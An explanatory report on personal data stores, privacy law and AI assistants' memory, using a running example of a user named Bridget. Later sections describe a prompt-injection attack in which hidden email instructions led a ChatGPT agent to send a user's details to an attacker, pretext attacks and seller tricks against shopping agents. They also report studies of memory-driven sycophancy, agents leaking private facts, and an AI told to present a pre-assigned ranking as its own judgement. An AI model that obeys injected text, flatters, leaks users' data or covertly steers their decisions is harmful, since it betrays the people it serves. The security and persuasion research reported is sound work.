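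Member states have rejected the new definition of personal data but changed their position on AI training. In April 2026, a draft of their position explicitly opposed the article on AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October they agreed a different position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced as a simplification. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that it keeps the existing definition but aims to "streamline AI training". Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes it as releasing personal data for AI training, and noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation".

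None of this is law yet. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* on the campaign website GDPR-OMNIBUS. Since the Cologne court has already accepted legitimate interests as a basis for AI training, a new article might change less in practice than its critics fear, but it would make such training harder to challenge elsewhere.

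### Who answers for data in a store

Moving data into a personal data store doesn't free companies from these laws. The GDPR puts the main responsibility on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. If Bridget's insurer reads her glucose folder to set her premium, it decides the purpose and is the controller for that use, wherever the readings are kept. A hosting company that only stores them on her instructions is normally a "processor", with fewer duties. It would become a controller if it analysed them for its own purposes.

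Esposito and colleagues write that using Solid doesn't by itself ensure compliance with the GDPR, and that it spreads the obligations among the pod's owner, its host and the apps. They would rather put protections in the Solid standard than leave them to each host.

Solid could leave people worse off by shifting a legal judgement onto them. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it has a lawful reason to use someone's data. Esposito and colleagues explain that Solid is meant to let pod owners decide for themselves whether a requester has such a reason. Bridget would have to judge whether an insurer's request was lawful, which is a question for a lawyer. If she wrongly approved it, the insurer would still be liable, but it would already have her readings.

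In another respect, Solid is stricter than the law. A pod releases nothing without its owner's permission, even for fraud checks that the GDPR allows without consent. A bank could hardly let suspected fraudsters withhold their records, so it would probably keep its own copy.

### Laws and stores compared

| Rule or tool | Who is covered | If the person does nothing | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR data minimisation | Everyone in the EU | Companies must still limit what they use | None |
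| GDPR consent for tracking | Everyone in the EU | Websites shouldn't track them | A decision on each website |
| Maryland's law | Residents, when dealing with larger businesses | Companies must still limit what they collect | None |
| California's DROP | Residents who sign up, about 1.4% so far | Brokers keep and sell their data | Ten minutes |
| Apple's prompt | iPhone users | Apps don't get the identifier | One tap per app |
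| Personal data store | People with a store, for services that use it | Companies keep their own copies | Setting it up, then a decision on each request |

The rules that require no effort from users protect the most people, including those who have never heard of them. They also don't depend on people refusing to share data, as the protection in Aridor and colleagues' result did. If a law limits what companies may keep about everyone, models can't learn from complete profiles of the people who share willingly. But these rules depend on regulators, who can rarely see what happens inside a company, while a refusal on an iPhone or in a data store takes effect immediately.

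Minimisation could also give companies their first reason to use personal data stores. If the law made Bridget's supermarket delete each receipt after the return period, and she kept her own copies in a data store, the supermarket would have to ask her before recommending a menu based on her past purchases.

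## AI assistants that draw on a user's own data

Most services have little reason to request data from a personal data store, because they already hold the records they need. AI assistants are an exception. Bridget's assistant, for example, could plan better meals if it had her glucose readings, which it can't collect itself. Assistants could therefore be the first popular service to benefit from the data in people's stores. Whether a store would limit or increase an assistant's power to model and manipulate people depends largely on who keeps the data once the assistant has read it.

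People already tell assistants things that no data broker knew. To estimate how much one conversation reveals, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had one AI model play each person while another offered support. A third model then tried to reconstruct the profile from the conversation. Although the model playing the person was told to keep personal details private, 33% to 41% of the 21 facts in each profile were recoverable, or about seven to nine. When the third model estimated a fact, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed something sensitive about the person's mental health, and short conversations were not noticeably safer.

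The people in this test were simulated, and a model supplied with a full profile may give more hints than a real person would. But the simulated users disclosed about as much as people in real counselling sessions. They also revealed far more about their feelings than adolescents did in the Instagram messages that Ding and colleagues studied, probably because someone who wants help has to describe the problem.

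### What assistants remember

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on a user's past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and, depending on the plan and region, connected apps such as Gmail. Since June 2026, it has also been able to connect to people's financial accounts and save "financial memories" (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026, *Annie, Are You Okay?*). It is getting better at using this data. In OpenAI's own tests, its factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

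In January 2026, Google gave Gemini a similar feature, which lets users connect their Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches. Anthropic's Claude keeps a summary of past conversations and can read email and calendars that the user connects.

ChatGPT users can read a summary of what it remembers and sometimes see which chats or emails contributed to an answer, but OpenAI warns that neither is complete. Deleting a fact can take several steps. Suppose Bridget mentions her diabetes in a chat and ChatGPT saves a note about it. Deleting the chat may not delete the note, and deleting the note doesn't delete the chat, so she would have to remove both, along with any file or connected email that mentions the disease. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring it up but doesn't delete it from its sources. OpenAI tells healthcare organisations not to enter patients' health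 information when they use the newest form of memory, because its contract for protecting such information doesn't cover that feature.

The companies differ most over advertising. Meta uses conversations with its AI to choose ads in most countries. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It said advertisers would not see anyone's chats, but it would match ads to the current conversation and, unless the user turned this off, to earlier ones. It also promised not to place ads beside conversations about health. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. Under OpenAI's arrangement, an insurer would learn almost nothing about Bridget, but what she had told ChatGPT could still affect which ads she saw.

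Users can move an assistant's memory of them to another assistant, but the methods are crude. Anthropic lets people export Claude's memory as text and paste in a summary from another assistant. ChatGPT users can download their chats or ask it what it remembers. European data portability law may not cover everything in such a memory, because it excludes inferences, and the assistant may have inferred an entry such as "worries about money before payday". Copying a memory also doesn't delete the original from the first assistant.

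### One question, four designs

Suppose Bridget asks her assistant which evenings went badly this week and what she should cook instead. To answer, it needs seven days of glucose readings and some information about what she eats.

If the provider holds the memory, as with most assistants today, her question and readings go to its servers. The model answers, and the provider may save a note that her readings rise after late shifts. The next time she asks, the assistant can use the note, so she doesn't have to explain. The provider can also use the note for anything its policy allows, and the policy can change.

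If her data sits in a pod instead, the assistant has to request the glucose folder. She can release only this week's readings, or let code inside the pod select and release only those from the three bad evenings. The assistant writes its new note back to the pod. But the provider still receives her question and everything the pod released. Unless it deletes its copy after each answer, it would build up a record of her bad evenings over a year of weekly questions.

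Sealed hardware is meant to spare users from having to trust the provider to delete their data. Before sending anything, Bridget's phone requests proof of what software the remote machine is running. A chip in the machine computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. The phone checks the fingerprint against a public list of approved software, then encrypts her question so that only that machine can decrypt it. The model processes her data inside the sealed environment, which returns an encrypted answer and erases everything else. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Meta and Google later announced their own. The provider can still see when Bridget sent her question and roughly how much data she sent.

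The seal can also be broken: in October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD chips. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most criminals but not a dishonest data centre operator.

If the model ran on Bridget's own phone, it could read the whole glucose folder without sending anything to anyone. It would have to be much smaller than the models in data centres, so its advice might be worse. Apple's 2025 model for phones had about three billion parameters, the numbers learned in training, while leading models probably have hundreds of billions or more. The assistant would also still reveal information when it acted for her. If it ordered the ingredients, the supermarket would learn what she was cooking.

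| Design | Who can read her question and readings | Who keeps the memory | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory held by the provider | The provider | The provider | Its policy, its owner or its security may change |
| Personal data store with a remote model | The provider, for whatever the store releases | Bridget, if the provider deletes its copy | She can't check that it does |
| Remote model in sealed hardware | Nobody outside the sealed machine | Bridget, or the provider in encrypted form | Physical attacks on the machine |
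| Model on her own device | Bridget | Bridget | A less capable model, and a phone she could lose |

None of these designs prevents the assistant from steering the user during the conversation, for example towards the products of a food company that pays the provider. Sealed hardware could help expose this if the public list included the model's instructions, since anyone could then read any instruction to promote a brand. It wouldn't expose a preference that the provider had trained into the model.

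The last two designs make it harder for the provider to learn by trial and error which suggestions lead people to buy. If the conversations stay sealed or on people's phones, the provider has to rely on sales figures, from which it can learn much less about any one person.

### Does personal advice change decisions?

In political experiments, personal data accounted for only about 5% of a chatbot's persuasive effect. That share may be different for everyday advice, because people often ask an assistant what to do when they don't have a firm opinion.

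Rahman and colleagues tested this on 240 American investors, who ranked the shares of three drug companies, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and then ranked them again. The shares were comparable, so no ranking was correct. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance and told it to present the ranking as its own judgement. For half of the participants, it connected its arguments to their income, job, household and values, without changing the facts or the recommendation.

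Among people who received the tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They moved an average of 1.48 points towards the AI's ranking, out of a possible 4, while the others moved 0.98. The personal data therefore accounted for 0.50 of the 1.48 points, or about 34% of the movement. The results are compatible with shares from about 10% to 48%, but even the bottom of that range is above the figure for politics.

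The effect may be narrower than it looks. Tailoring changed how people ranked three similar options, where a small push can be enough, but it made no detectable difference to how likely they said they were to invest in the company the AI favoured. Still, many everyday choices are between similar options, such as which policy to buy or which recipe to cook. Participants noticed the tailoring and said the AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as more trustworthy or more often right. A company that judged its assistant by those ratings would have missed the change in users' decisions.

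Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that tailoring an AI's arguments to people could make it less persuasive. They told 407 people in the UK about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier, and about experts who wanted money set aside for its risks. An AI then argued that the experts were exaggerating. It either explained its arguments through the person's job, studies or hobbies, used a warm tone with praise and emojis, did both, or did neither. The plain version, which did neither, was the most persuasive. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made the AI about 7 points less effective, on a 100-point scale, at reducing people's confidence in the experts. The version with both did about as well as the plain one.

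The two experiments' results might conflict because the personal data differed. A person's income is a reason to prefer one share to another, whereas an analogy from gardening only lengthens an argument about flood barriers. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such padding may have diluted the arguments. If relevance explains the conflict, a personal data store could make an assistant considerably more persuasive on subjects to which its data are relevant. Bridget's glucose readings would help it sell her a meal plan but not persuade her to support a political party. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle whether relevance is the explanation.

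Both lasted only a few minutes. The five-day study in *Tailored to you*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, had participants talk with an AI about relationships. One version of the AI had no information about the participant, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a summary of their answers to a survey that typically took 26 minutes.

Everyone felt closer to the AI as the days passed, but neither memory nor the survey increased this feeling. To test for over-reliance, the researchers had the AI suggest new uses for a household object, including some that were impossible. People who had used the personalised versions accepted no more of the impossible uses than the control group did. The memory group may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones. The researchers counted an average of 3.34 personal disclosures in the memory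 group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, memory encourages people to disclose more of the personal information it stores, though the increase over five days was small.

People in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the AI's advice after the first conversation, but personal data probably had little to do with this. The memory version had no stored information about users on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise are a likelier cause. After five days, people who had used the memory version or the version without personal data felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group showed no such decline. Since the decline also occurred without personal data, a personal data store that withheld everything would not have prevented it.

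### Flattery

An assistant with access to its user's data can also become more flattering, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of AI conversations from 38 people and compared how models replied with and without this background. A memory profile, which condenses the conversations into notes about the user, increased excessive agreement the most, by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

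Some of this effect comes from having any background at all. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, became 15% more agreeable when the researchers gave it invented conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Models also echoed people's viewpoints more, but only when they could infer those viewpoints from the conversations. The study included only 38 people and used models from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants.

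Flattery matters because it can influence people without anybody intending it to. Suppose Bridget has complained to her assistant about her sister for months, then asks whether she was right to miss her sister's birthday. An assistant that remembers the complaints may take her side where a stranger would tell her to apologise. *Tailored to you* cites earlier experiments in which flattering advice made people less willing to act generously in such conflicts.

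A personal data store would let Bridget read the notes about her sister and withhold them before she asked her question. She could get much the same protection from a temporary chat in ChatGPT, which can answer without using its memory. Either way, she would first have to suspect that the notes were affecting the answer. If she moved her notes to a new assistant, they could lead it to flatter her too.

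### Agents that say too much

Assistants increasingly fill in forms and write to people on a user's behalf, so they also decide what information to share with others. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would reveal sensitive information while doing such tasks. GPT-4 did so in 25.68% of cases and Llama 3 in 38.69%, even when instructed to protect privacy.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a full data store. It gave models more than 100 personal facts about each of its invented users, and tasks for which some facts were necessary and others inappropriate to share. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the facts it should have withheld. GPT-5 had revealed only 0.1% after one task, but 9.6% after 40. Running each task five times raised this to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time. Telling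 models to be careful didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

Small error rates add up for anyone who uses an agent every day. If Bridget's agent wrongly mentioned her diabetes in 1% of tasks, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 40 tasks would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Some disclosures may not count as mistakes. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search, which gives whoever runs the search a hint about the user's health.

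Outsiders can also trick an agent into revealing more. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues had an outsider invent a pretext for needing irrelevant information from an assistant built on Gemini Ultra. This reduced the share of the user's data that the assistant protected from 94% to 45%. The researchers then had a separate model choose the data needed for the task before the assistant had any contact with the outsider. Protection rose to 97%, because the assistant never received the rest of the data. A personal data store would be a natural place to run that separate model, much as openPDS runs a service's code inside the store.

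Access permissions alone wouldn't be enough to protect a user's data. In September 2025, the security company Radware described an attack on a ChatGPT research agent that could read users' Gmail. The attacker sent the user an email with invisible instructions. When the user asked the agent to go through their inbox, it followed those instructions and sent personal details to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it. A Solid pod would have allowed the same theft, because every request would have come from an assistant the pod's owner had authorised.

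The more a store contains, the more such an attack can take. Suppose Bridget spreads her records evenly across ten services, each with a 1% chance of a breach in a year. She has nearly a 10% chance of losing some records, but almost no chance of losing them all. If she keeps them all in one store with the same 1% risk, she is much less likely to lose any, but a breach exposes all of them. The average number of records lost is the same in both cases. Losing them all at once is probably more harmful, because a thief can do more with records of her salary, diagnosis and bad evenings together than separately. If the ten services also keep their copies, she faces both risks.

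### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Users of Character.AI talk to invented characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and users' conversations became part of a dispute over what it could sell.

Character.AI's privacy policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). American law requires the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy. In the genetic testing company 23andMe's 2025 bankruptcy, the ombudsman was Neil Richards, who helped develop the proposed duty of loyalty. Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require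 one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

Thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C. set nine conditions for handling Character.AI's user data, but the company's standard sale contract omitted all nine (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The first named bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Its $10 million offer depended on a court order allowing the chats to be moved without asking users again, and the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

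In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction off Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and came with users' IP addresses and risk scores the company had given some users. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data.

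Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the data is moving with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that the accounts of under-18s are excluded. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Even if the buyer were paying only for the adult American accounts, and not for the brand, the apps and the AI models, it would be paying about $1.70 an account.

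If users had kept their chat histories in their own stores, and the company had kept no copies, Smirks and Pangs would have bought a service without an archive of their chats. People who liked their characters could have given the new owner access, and anyone who had confided in a "therapist" could have refused. An attorney general would not have needed to ask a judge for permission on their behalf.

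But the company's computers produced the characters' replies, so the text would have passed through them anyway, and only a rule or sealed hardware could have stopped the company from keeping it. The company inferred the risk scores itself, so they would probably never have been in anyone's store. Data store companies can also go bankrupt. If the host could read the pods it held, its customers could face the same dispute. If only the customers had the keys, a buyer would get files it couldn't read.

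### An assistant on the user's side

Some supporters of data stores hope that an assistant could protect its user from persuasion by others. In May 2025, Schneier's *Privacy for Agentic AI* described Inrupt's version, an "agentic wallet" that combines a person's data and transactions with general information, answers questions and eventually acts for its owner. Inrupt was working with Visa so that shops, banks and AI developers could test it.

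A wallet can limit what a seller learns. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy and for how much. Bridget could authorise £40 of groceries, and the shop could check her signature and see what she was buying without seeing her readings or her bank balance.

The best evidence that an assistant can defend its user comes from fraud detection. Heiding and colleagues, who had an AI write phishing emails, also tested whether models could recognise them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught well over 90% with few false alarms. Google's Pixel phones can already use a small on-device model to detect signs of a scam during a call and warn the user.

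Personal records would help most when a scam relies on a false claim about the victim. If a caller told Bridget that she had missed a payment, an assistant with her bank records could check at once. To catch a romance scam, it would have to read her private messages and notice that a new friend kept asking about her savings. To counter a misleading political argument, it would mainly need facts about the policy.

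An AI can also undo persuasion that has already worked. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted for at least two months. Yazan and colleagues point out that all the conversations were personalised, so the experiment can't show whether the personal information was necessary. In their own experiment, 54% to 60% of the people who had first accepted the experts' budget rejected it after a short conversation with the AI. An assistant with this ability could talk Bridget out of believing an insurer's sales pitch, but it could also talk her out of following her dietitian's advice.

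Warning her about other people's tactics might not work. The investors in the share experiment could tell that the AI was using their personal details and influencing them, but they still moved towards its ranking. An assistant that dealt with the insurer for her would avoid this problem, but the assistant might be manipulated instead. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, in which AI agents shopped on customers' behalf and some sellers tried to trick the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, but under the strongest attacks GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the dishonest sellers.

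Nobody appears to have tested how an assistant with years of one person's records performs against a skilled human or AI persuader. Such an assistant would have to see most of what reaches its user, and would know more about Bridget than any insurer could. Running it on her phone would keep that knowledge from its maker, and a duty of loyalty would forbid the maker from selling influence over her. She would need both protections, because running the model on her phone would not stop it from being biased, and a loyal company could still go bankrupt.
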